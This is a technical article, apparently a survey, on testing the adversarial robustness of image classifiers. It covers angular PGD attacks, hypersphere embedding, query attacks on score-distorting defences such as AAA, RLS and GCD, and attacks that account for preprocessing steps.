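$$L_{\text{SI}} = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

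The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD. The attacker chooses $s$, and Xu and colleagues settled on 15. The attacker needs the features and the final layer's weights as well as the logits, so the attack works only with white-box access and on a classifier whose last layer is linear.

For the toy cat picture with features (1, 2), the feature arrow has length 2.24 and the numbers are:

| Class | Logit | Length of weights | Cosine | Probability at s = 1 | Probability at s = 15 |
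|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1.41 | 0.949 | 42.8% | 69.3% |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0.894 | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Truck | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 16.6% | practically 0 |

If the defender multiplies the logits by ten, the logits and the weight lengths change but the angles don't. At $s = 15$, the gradient for the two features is therefore (−1.41, 0.70) whatever the defender's factor, and lowering the first feature makes the model classify this cat as a dog. The objective also works on the two-class example where cross-entropy failed at a factor of 4. Its gradient there is about (−0.00015, 0.00037) at every factor, so PGD lowers the first feature as it should.

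Xu and colleagues describe $s$ as a constant that improves numerical stability, but it also controls how the attack distributes weight among the wrong classes. At $s = 1$ the toy gradient shrinks to (−0.08, 0.04), because the push towards "truck" cancels more than a third of the push towards "dog". Cosines differ by at most 2, so at $s = 1$ the nearest wrong class gets at most about 7.4 times the weight of the farthest one. With SI-PGD, the defender no longer controls the scale, but the tester still has to choose a good value for $s$.

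### What the lengths and offsets were doing

The feature length multiplies every class equally, so dropping it does not change which class ranks first. Dropping the weight lengths and offsets can change the top class, because they differ between classes.

A toy picture with features (0.5, 2) has logits of 2.5 for cat and 2 for dog, so the model answers "cat". The cosines are 0.86 for cat and 0.97 for dog, because the cat logit is higher partly due to a longer weight vector, and vector length doesn't affect the cosine. The picture therefore already counts as misclassified under the cosine objective. This does little harm if the attack keeps going, since the loss continues to rise past that point. An attack that stops as soon as the cosines favour a wrong class would stop too early, and the tester has to count successes by the original model's answers.

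Offsets can even send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the dog class had an offset of −5, so that its logit for the original toy picture was −3. The nearest rival would then be "truck", and the attack should lower the second feature to reach it. SI-PGD ignores the offset, so it still puts nearly all its weight on "dog" and raises the second feature, which moves the picture away from "truck". An offset that large is contrived, but a tester can check for the problem by ranking the classes by cosine and by logit on clean pictures and counting how often the two rankings disagree.

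### Whether the gradient can vanish

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that the gradient of their objective is never zero. They argue that a zero gradient would require the correct class's probability to be practically 1, which would take a wider gap between the cosines than their range of −1 to 1 allows. This bound on the probability is right for $s = 1$, where the probability cannot exceed 88% with two classes.

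The experiments, however, use $s = 15$, which allows a gap of up to 30, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to 1 at a gap of about 17. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats rounding as a problem only at gaps of 100,000 and above. On a ten-class problem this may rarely matter. If the ten weight arrows are spread as evenly as possible, a picture whose features line up exactly with its own class has a scaled gap of 16.7, just below the limit. With less evenly spread weights, the gap could exceed the limit.

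A probability below 1 is also not enough to guarantee a gradient, because the cosine itself can be flat. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, study networks that learn from unlabelled data by comparing directions. They give the length of the cosine's gradient with respect to the features, which in the notation used here is

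$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos\theta_k \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta_k}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The sine is zero when the two vectors point in the same or opposite directions. Suppose two classes have the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an image has the features (5, 0). The cosines are 1 and −1, so both sines are zero and SI-PGD's gradient is zero for any $s$. The margin loss gives the gradient (−2, 0), which points in the correct direction.

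PGD would usually avoid this problem, since its random start moves the features slightly off the line. Dividing by a large $\lVert h \rVert$ is also harmless, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The more serious limit is that SI-PGD, like the logit-based losses, cannot restore a gradient lost deeper inside the network.

### How much stronger the attack is

To test scale invariance, Xu and colleagues took a model trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, and multiplied its logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Accuracy under cross-entropy PGD changed a great deal with the factor but stayed flat under SI-PGD. They did not plot accuracy under the margin loss, which would also stay flat with sign steps.

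The main comparison uses unmodified logits and covers seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy after a single run. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower accuracy was with SI-PGD than with the margin loss.

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | SI-PGD | Lead over margin, one run | Lead over margin, five restarts |
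|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.64% | 57.47% | 54.95% | 54.65% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| TRADES | 57.16% | 57.15% | 55.45% | 55.27% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Pre-training (extra data) | 59.60% | 60.39% | 58.27% | 57.09% | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| RST (extra data) | 65.05% | 64.73% | 63.09% | 62.34% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 55.41% | 53.42% | 51.50% | 51.32% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MART, WideResNet (extra data) | 64.77% | 62.65% | 61.04% | 60.60% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
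| HYDRA (extra data) | 62.84% | 62.41% | 60.54% | 60.13% | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Xu and colleagues highlight improvements of about 2, 3 and 4 points over cross-entropy PGD. Most of that gain comes from no longer applying cross-entropy to the logits, which the much older margin loss also avoids. A lead of 0.18 points is 18 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs. On four of the seven models, five restarts with the margin loss beat a single run of SI-PGD.

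SI-PGD is also not always the stronger attack, although the paper says it "consistently outperforms all other attacks". In further tables in the same paper, the margin loss was stronger on three of twelve CIFAR-10 models trained without angles. On one of these, trained with a fast method called GAT, accuracy was 50.47% under the margin loss and 51.89% under SI-PGD, a wider gap than any of SI-PGD's leads in the table above. SI-PGD did better on all the comparable models for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), by 0.07 to 0.96 points.

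AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than either attack. On the eight CIFAR-10 models where Xu and colleagues ran both AutoAttack and SI-PGD, accuracy was 2.2 to 4.0 points lower under AutoAttack, and on four SVHN models it was 5.2 to 6.1 points lower. SI-PGD is best used as an extra run alongside a margin or MIFPE attack.

### Training with the same angles

Xu and colleagues also turned the cosine into a defence, which they call SI. It changes adversarial training in two places. The training loop searches for adversarial examples with the cosine objective, and the training loss gains an extra term with a weight of 0.2:

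$$L_{\text{extra}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The margin $m$, set to 0.2, makes the task harder by slightly lowering the correct class's cosine. For the toy cat picture, it cuts the probability of "cat" from 69% to 10%, so training keeps turning the features towards the cat weights even though the network already classifies the picture correctly. The margin is meant to make the network improve by changing directions, since it could otherwise lower its loss by growing its weights and logits.

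The results for MART, a method that gives extra weight to pictures the model is likely to get wrong, depend heavily on the attack. These are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Test | MART | MART with the angular term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 80.99% | 81.46% | 0.47 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 57.11% | 61.02% | 3.91 |
| PGD, margin | 52.38% | 52.49% | 0.11 |
| SI-PGD | 52.27% | 53.90% | 1.63 |
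| AutoAttack | 48.71% | 49.09% | 0.38 |
| SPSA (uses only scores) | 54.91% | 55.23% | 0.32 |
| RayS (uses only labels) | 53.42% | 53.88% | 0.46 |

SPSA and RayS do not backpropagate through the model, so a misleading gradient cannot weaken them. Like AutoAttack, they show that the real gain is under half a point, a tenth of what cross-entropy PGD suggests. The same pattern held across all eight CIFAR-10 comparisons (four training methods on two architectures). Accuracy under PGD rose in every comparison, by 2.3 points on average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in five and fell in three, with an average gain of 0.1 points.

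The defence did better on SVHN. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points with all four training methods, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. This is decent evidence that the defence has a modest but real benefit on that dataset.

Xu and colleagues argue that the defence does not mask gradients, partly because strong attacks lower accuracy more than weak ones. The figures they cite for this come from models trained without the angular term. They also point out that the defended TRADES model keeps 50.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same model without the angular term keeps 50.06%, so nearly all of that robustness comes from adversarial training.

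The SI-PGD row in the table is the one to be careful with, because a model trained on examples from one attack may learn to resist that attack in particular. Xu and colleagues show how far this can go by training a ResNet-18 with TRADES using different values of $s$.

| s in training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No angular term | 55.23% | 52.67% | 52.24% | 50.06% |
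| 10 | 58.03% | 53.21% | 53.34% | 50.05% |
| 15 | 58.73% | 53.56% | 54.77% | 50.60% |
| 30 | 58.26% | 52.94% | 56.33% | 50.12% |
| 60 | 57.38% | 52.20% | 58.47% | 49.06% |

As $s$ grows from 10 to 60, accuracy under SI-PGD rises by five points while accuracy under AutoAttack drops by one. At $s = 60$, SI-PGD is weaker than plain cross-entropy PGD. Someone who tested only with SI-PGD would pick the $s = 60$ model as the most robust of the five, although it has the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. If the attack's $s$ rose along with the training's, rounding may be part of the cause, since at $s = 60$ a cosine gap of 0.29 is enough to round the probability to 1.

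### Hypersphere embedding

The SI defence adds angles to a classifier that still predicts from its logits, whereas an earlier method, hypersphere embedding, predicts from the angles themselves. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale the features and each class's weights to length 1 and remove the offsets, so each logit is a cosine. They multiply the cosines by 15 and apply a margin of 0.2 during training, but do neither at prediction time.

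The finished model's logits all lie between −1 and 1, which weakens cross-entropy PGD just as dividing the logits by a large number does, so a tester could overestimate the model's robustness. Pang and colleagues checked for this with an adaptive attack that puts the training scale and margin back into the loss. The baseline in the table is ordinary adversarial training.

| Attack | Baseline | With hypersphere embedding | Gain |
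|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 5.39 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 5.96 |
| Adaptive PGD, 20 steps | not run | 55.25% | 1.28 over plain PGD on the baseline |
| Adaptive PGD, 500 steps | not run | 52.54% | 0.91 over plain PGD on the baseline |

The adaptive attack removed about four-fifths of the gain. Another experiment fits the same explanation. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.46% with only the features normalised, 53.93% with only the weights normalised, and 58.95% with both. If only one is normalised, the network can still produce large logits by increasing the other. The large gain appeared only when normalising both prevented this. Results with FAB, which does not depend on the logit scale, are mixed, with a gain of 3.2 points over the same baseline but a loss of 0.1 with TRADES.

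Hypersphere embedding showed no gain on CIFAR-10 when it was later measured with AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues added it to TRADES on a ResNet-18, and accuracy rose from 55.23% to 61.45% under cross-entropy PGD but fell from 50.06% to 49.86% under AutoAttack. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*, report that AutoAttack accuracy fell from 53.06% to 52.11% for TRADES on a larger network, and from 51.80% to 51.65% for ordinary adversarial training. Several of their PGD figures are identical to those of Pang and colleagues, so only their AutoAttack figures look like new evidence.

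SI-PGD should work best on a classifier that ranks its classes by cosine alone, because dropping lengths and offsets then loses nothing. On the CIFAR-10 model with hypersphere embedding, it reduced accuracy to 51.57%, ten points lower than under cross-entropy PGD and half a point lower than under the margin loss. But on the CIFAR-100 version, accuracy was 29.34% under SI-PGD and 25.51% under the margin loss. This may be because an $s$ of 15 still spreads the attack too widely with 100 classes, in which case a larger value would help.

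Fakorede and colleagues' defence builds on hypersphere embedding. It penalises the angle between an adversarial example's features and the correct class's weights, and it pushes the weights of different classes apart. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 8.1 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack, where it was slightly below plain TRADES. Adding the angle penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.97% to 53.10% but lowered it under 500-step PGD from 62.34% to 61.52%. A developer who tuned this defence with cross-entropy PGD would therefore have dropped the angle penalty.

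### Angles in other attacks

Attacking through angles is older than SI-PGD. In 2020, Pang and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with and without normalising the features in the attack's loss. Normalising them lowered accuracy from 67.09% to 62.89% after one PGD step and from 50.37% to 33.75% after two. They argue that changing the length of the features does not help the attack, because it cannot change the predicted class when there are no offsets.

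The cosine gradient doesn't always follow the shortest path to the boundary. In the toy classifier, the shortest move from the cat picture to the dog boundary has length 1 and also shortens the feature arrow. Moving at right angles to the arrow, as the cosine gradient does, requires a move of length 1.12. The measured gain from using angles is large, but it comes from attacks of one or two steps, and a longer attack has more steps in which to correct a poor direction.

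No one seems to have tested SI-PGD independently, and later comparisons of attack losses leave it out. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 29 of the most robust public models to compare cross-entropy, DLR, the margin loss, MIFPE and a mixed loss with its own proposal, the gap between two probabilities. Those probabilities come from a softmax, so this loss, unlike SI-PGD's, still depends on the logit scale.

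Recent gains have come from combining existing losses. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switch to DLR. A refined version first moves away from an unlikely class for a few steps. On 11 of 12 robust models, it came within 0.2 points of the targeted DLR attack, and on one CIFAR-10 network it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack. They did not try an angular loss in either phase.

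## Testing a service that returns rescaled scores

If an attacker sees only the returned scores, a defender can mislead the attacker by distorting them. A tester has to find out whether the distorted scores still contain enough information to guide an attack.

### How query attacks use scores

Query attacks usually try to lower the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival:

$$M(x) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

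This is the margin loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive as long as the model classifies the input correctly. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can still compute it, because $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$.

Some attacks estimate the gradient of the margin from differences in scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with a method called NES, which needs far fewer queries than changing one pixel at a time. It draws $n$ random directions $u_i$, queries the model a small distance $\sigma$ either way along each, and combines the differences. In the form given by *Output Randomization* (2021), applied here to the margin, the estimate is

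$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M(x+\sigma u_i) - M(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The attack then takes a PGD step using this estimate. For example, the toy cat picture with features (1, 2) has a margin of 1, which depends only on the first feature. Changing that feature by 0.1 in each direction gives margins of 1.1 and 0.9, so the estimated slope is (1.1 − 0.9)/0.2 = 1, which is correct.

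*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that searches at random instead. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each using the full perturbation budget. Every later query changes one randomly placed square, and the attack keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000.

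Every decision in Square Attack compares two returned scores, so a defender who can reverse the comparison makes the attack discard useful changes.

### AAA and the Pendulum attack

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence, AAA, that does this with a fixed rule. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$, normally 6, and bends the margin within each interval. If $a$ is the midpoint of the interval, the linear and sine versions return

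$$M_{\text{linear}} = a - (M - a), \qquad M_{\text{sine}} = M - 0.7\,\tau\,\sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(M-a)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

AAA then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps until they have roughly this margin and a well-calibrated confidence, so ordinary users lose very little. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the sine version lowered the average calibration error of a CIFAR-10 model from 2.7% to 2.2%.

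| Real margin | Returned by linear AAA | Returned by sine AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

With the linear version, every small improvement an attacker makes from a real margin of 5 looks like a step in the wrong direction. With the sine version, the attacker makes progress until the real margin is about 4.3 and then gets stuck. Chen and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 model with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model.

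An attacker can beat the linear version by trying to raise the returned margin. With the sine version, the returned margin rises in some places and falls in others, so neither direction works throughout, but an attacker can alternate between them. The Pendulum attack, which Dashtbani and colleagues built into Square Attack, works to lower the returned margin until $k$ steps in a row have failed, then works to raise it until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. In the table, it would start at a real margin of 4.3, raise the returned margin to its peak at a real margin of about 1.7, and then lower it until the model makes a mistake.

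Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) describe the same tactic in *Dashed Line Defense*, and Javeri and colleagues later used it to compare defences. All three teams attacked sine AAA with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (12.75/255), but they allowed very different numbers of queries. The table shows the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Queries allowed | Failed steps before reversing | Plain Square Attack | With reversals |
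|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | 26.7% | 40.5% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 23 | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 45.8% | 81.4% |

The query limit probably explains much of the variation between rows, but not all of it, because the models also differ. Successful Pendulum attacks on the CIFAR-10 model took 2,946 queries on average, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped many of them early.

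### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always give an attacker a direction to follow, and in February 2026 they proposed one full of jumps. Their Dashed Line Defense also uses intervals of length 6. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval and $u = M - b$, it returns one of two values:

$$M_{\text{high}} = b + 1.8 + 0.7u, \qquad M_{\text{low}} = b + 1.8 - 0.3u$$

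The choice depends on where $M$ falls among 25 narrow stripes that cover half of the interval. The service returns real margins of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 as 0.3, 0.6, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.5. An attacker who tries to lower the returned margin gets stuck at 0.3, and one who tries to raise it gets stuck at 3.9.

They tested four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 2,500 queries each. Two are the plain and reversing versions. The third accepts a worse step half the time, and the fourth uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse steps often at first and less often later. The table shows the WideResNet-50's remaining accuracy under each version.

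| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Sine AAA | Linear AAA | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accepts worse steps half the time | 36.4% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues take 60.9% as the defence's worst-case accuracy and note that this is well above the worst case for either version of AAA. But the same simulated annealing attack leaves an undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, while the plain attack reduces it to 1.6%. Simulated annealing as they set it up is a poor attack, and this explains the 60.9% more than the defence does. At its starting temperature, the attack has a 79% chance of accepting a step that raises the returned margin by 6, so it uses many of its early queries without making progress. A tester should check that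 an adaptive attack still breaks the undefended model before using it to judge a defence.

The definition also suggests a much better attack. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which of the two formulas produced a score. But within an interval, the high formula never gives less than $b + 1.8$ and the low formula never gives more, so the returned margin reveals which one applied. The attacker takes $b$ as the largest multiple of 6 that doesn't exceed the returned margin, calls the remainder $r$, and computes

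$$u = \frac{r - 1.8}{0.7} \ \text{ if } r > 1.8, \qquad u = \frac{1.8 - r}{0.3} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A returned margin of 0.3 correctly gives a real margin of 5, and 3.9 gives 3. Each calculation needs only one query. The method follows algebraically from the published definition, but no one seems to have tested it as an attack. The attacker must know the interval length and the slopes. A defender could keep these secret, but they are constants, so an attacker could try to estimate them over many queries. The returned scores must also be precise enough to recover the margin.

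Fu and colleagues reject a version that picks between the formulas at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appear and keep the larger one. They say this takes an average of five queries per input when both values are equally likely. The correct average is three, the same as for tossing a fair coin until both sides have come up.

### Random factors and random noise

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies the logits at every query by a new factor $c$, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10. If the toy picture's two nudged versions get factors of 2 and 5, the service returns margins of 2.2 and 4.5 instead of 1.1 and 0.9. The estimated slope is then −11.5 instead of 1, and a gradient-based attack moves in the wrong direction.

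During Square Attack, the service eventually multiplies one query's scores by a very small factor, which makes the margin look close to zero. The attack keeps the change it tried in that query whether or not it helped, and then rejects real improvements because their factors are larger.

An older defence adds random noise to the logits. Dashtbani and colleagues compare RLS with a version that Aithal and Li proposed in 2022, using noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise averages out to zero, so an attacker can remove it by repeating each query and averaging the answers, a simple use of expectation over transformation (EOT). With noise of that size, the difference between two margins has a standard deviation of 2, so an attacker trying to detect a change of 0.1 needs roughly 400 answers for each input just to bring the noise down to the size of the change.

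Averaging also works against RLS if the attacker can make enough queries. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack for up to 1,000 steps on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging 1, 5 or 10 answers at each step, so the total number of queries grows with the number of answers averaged. The table shows the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18.

| Answers averaged per step | Total queries allowed | RLS, factors 0.5–10 | RLS, factors 0.5–1,000 | Noise on the logits |
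|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 69.9% |

In a separate run on 1,000 pictures, averaging 100 answers removed most of the protection RLS gave, raising the attack's success to 74.1% for the narrower range and 73.2% for the wider one. The query limit is unclear because Dashtbani and colleagues equate 10,000 queries at 100 per step with 500 steps, when it should be 100 steps.

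They also argue that RLS gives "genuine robustness" because raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries, without averaging, increased Square Attack's success by only about two points. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that Square Attack had stopped improving much, and a better attack might still succeed. Their results for sine AAA are just as flat, with 44.5% success at 5,000 queries and 46.2% at 10,000, yet the Pendulum attack broke AAA within the same limit.

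With factors from 0.5 to 1,000 and no averaging, successful attacks took only 10 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended model. RLS hasn't made the attack faster; the average counts only successes, which are probably on pictures that the model misclassifies after almost any perturbation, so the attacker hardly needs scores. Success rates also vary between experiments. With factors of 0.5 to 10 and a limit of 10,000 queries, plain Square Attack succeeded on 56.4%, 59.9% and 69.3% of pictures in three tables for the same model, so small differences between defences mean little.

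The choice of attack matters more. On the ResNet-18 with factors of 0.5 to 10, SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient, had a success rate of 18.8%, while NES reached 79.4%. NES combined 30 random samples at every step in these tests, which probably averaged out some of the randomness on its own. Testing with SignHunter alone would have made RLS look very strong.

### Cancelling the random factor

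Averaging is a wasteful way to attack RLS, because each answer contains several scores that share the same factor. Dashtbani and colleagues derive the equation that an attacker needs. If $p_i$ is the original probability of class $i$ and $p'_i$ is the one returned, then

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^c$$

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier:

$$\log p'_i - \log p'_j = c\,(\log p_i - \log p_j) = c\,(z_i - z_j)$$

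Dividing this by the same expression for another pair of classes removes $c$:

$$\frac{\log p'_i - \log p'_j}{\log p'_i - \log p'_k} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{z_i - z_k}$$

For the toy picture, with cat, dog and truck as $i$, $j$ and $k$, the ratio is 1/3 at every factor. At a factor of 0.1, for example, the service returns 37.8%, 34.2% and 28.0%, so the two differences in log-probability are about 0.1 and 0.3. If $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three highest-scoring classes, the ratio is the DLR loss with its sign reversed, computed from returned scores, and it falls to zero as the model approaches a mistake. Square Attack could use this ratio in place of the margin, with one query per step and no averaging.

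This argument is algebraic, and there seems to be no published test of the ratio. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging against RLS, and Javeri and colleagues tested averaging and Pendulum. The ratio may work less well in practice than the algebra suggests, because it shares DLR's drawback of rewarding a lower score for the third class.

The ratio also fails when the returned probabilities round to 0 or 1, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. In 32-bit arithmetic, the toy picture's "truck" probability rounds to 0 at a factor of about 34. Every factor between 0.5 and 10 avoids this. With a range of 0.5 to 1,000, only about 3% of answers would be usable, and the attacker would have to repeat each query about 30 times to get one. A service that rounds to four decimal places would return 0 for "truck" at any factor above about 3.3. Like DLR, the ratio needs at least three classes.

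Rounding doesn't protect a service that returns the logits themselves, since the attacker can divide their differences directly. In some places, Dashtbani and colleagues describe the defence as returning confidence scores, but in their threat model the service returns scaled logits. A tester should therefore find out what the service returns, and to how many digits, before choosing an attack.

### Gradient Confusion and the limits of averaging

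Averaging reduces noise because random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is an error that is the same every time. If a service always returns a margin of 0.3 when the real margin is 5, the average of 100 answers is still 0.3, so the 99 extra queries don't improve the attacker's estimate.

Gradient Confusion (GCD), which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, uses this kind of error. For each query, it computes how the logits respond to changes in the input. It then looks for a set of probabilities whose implied margin gradient points as far as possible from the true gradient, while keeping the total change to the probabilities within 0.5. It rescales the result to sum to 1 and, if necessary, swaps two scores to restore the original top class.

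GCD makes scores less useful to ordinary users than RLS or AAA does. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, GCD's absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA. GCD's average exceeds the 0.5 limit, perhaps because the rescaling and swapping come after the optimisation. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

Javeri and colleagues limit every attack to 1,000 queries, a tenth of the limit that Dashtbani and colleagues use. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 0.05, plain Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of pictures without a defence, 47.3% with RLS, 43.4% with AAA and 30.7% with GCD. They then ran two adaptive attacks on a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

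| Defence | Averaging 10 answers | Pendulum | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

GCD has the lowest figure in the last column, but plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures when this model used GCD. Both adaptive attacks were therefore weaker here than the attack they were meant to improve. If we also count the plain attack, GCD's lead over RLS's 36.2% shrinks from 6.1 points to at most 2.4.

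Averaging was bound to do badly against GCD, which is deterministic and so gives the same answer all ten times a query is repeated. If each repeat counts towards the 1,000-query limit, the attack also gets only 100 steps. Pendulum was designed for AAA's wave, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work on GCD. The comparison is fair evidence that GCD resists two attacks aimed at other defences, but it doesn't include an attack designed for GCD.

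GCD is also weaker in practice than its theory suggests. Javeri and colleagues show that attacks slow down most when the exposed gradient points more than 90° away from the true one. The angles they report are mostly smaller. They were often near 50° on ImageNet and averaged between 25° and 28° during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 pictures. A small step 50° off course still makes 64% as much progress as one in the right direction. For random search, their theorem implies wrong decisions on about 28% of very small steps at 50°, and 15% at 27°. An attack could make up for these errors with more queries, so the results at 1,000 queries are weak evidence of how the defence would perform at 10,000.

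### Attacks that use only labels

RLS and the Dashed Line Defense never change the top class, GCD restores it when necessary, and AAA changes it only rarely. An attacker who uses only labels therefore gets almost exactly the same answers as from the undefended classifier. Fu and colleagues say their defence "neither helps nor harms" in this setting. Adding noise to the logits can change the label, so it may hinder such an attack slightly, but it also lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points on the models that Dashtbani and colleagues tested.

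A tester can run a label-only attack, such as RayS, directly on the undefended classifier, and the result will hold for any wrapper that preserves the top class. The result also limits how much protection the wrapper can give, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the labels. Chen and colleagues justify leaving out label-only attacks on the grounds that they need far more queries than score-based ones. That is reasonable if the service can detect or block anyone who sends thousands of similar queries. If it can't, an attacker with the 10,000 queries that Dashtbani and colleagues allow could use a label-only attack, and distorting the scores would make almost no difference.

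## Testing a fixed preprocessing step

Unlike a wrapper that only distorts scores, a preprocessing step can also hinder label-only attacks. But if the step treats every picture the same way, an attacker who knows the step can predict its effect, so a fair test has to use an attack that exploits this knowledge.

### What each step does to a perturbation

**Reduced colour depth** rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With $i$ bits per value, it computes

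$$g(x) = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

Three bits give eight levels. A change disappears unless it carries the pixel past the midpoint between two levels.

**JPEG compression** also rounds, but instead of rounding pixel values, it splits the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily, and a faint perturbation often consists largely of fine patterns.

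**Total-variation smoothing** replaces the input with a similar picture in which neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. The best-known version, from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), first drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest, so it is only partly a fixed step.

Resizing discards or averages pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide by nearest neighbour, the simplest method, keeps about one pixel in 21, so the attacker's changes to the other 20 have no effect.

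An attack on the classifier without its preprocessing step often ends just past the decision boundary, so removing part of the perturbation is enough to undo it. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured this by rounding an ImageNet classifier's inputs to 4-bit colour, using attacks that didn't take the rounding into account. Rounding raised accuracy from 10% to 84% against a Carlini–Wagner attack that looks for the smallest change, but only from 0% to 4% against the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. The classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 76% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 99.7% for the basic iterative method, so the basic iterative method had probably gone much further past the boundary.

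### Attacking the whole pipeline

For a classifier $F$ and a preprocessing step $T$, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines a successful attack as a picture $z$ close to $x$ with $F(T(z)) \neq F(T(x))$. The budget applies to the picture the attacker submits. A test can proceed as follows:

1. List everything that happens between the submitted file and the classifier, including resizing and cropping that nobody thinks of as a defence.
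2. Backpropagate through every step that has a useful gradient. Resizing and cropping are linear, so this is easy, and Guo and colleagues point out that it also works for a median filter.
3. For each remaining step, use a backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
4. Run PGD on the submitted picture, with more steps than usual.
5. Save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, send it through the real pipeline, and count the errors there.

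Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for steps that have no gradient or a useless one. It needs a differentiable function $\tilde g$ that behaves roughly like the real step $g$. The forward pass uses the real step:

$$v = g(x), \qquad L = L(f(v), y)$$

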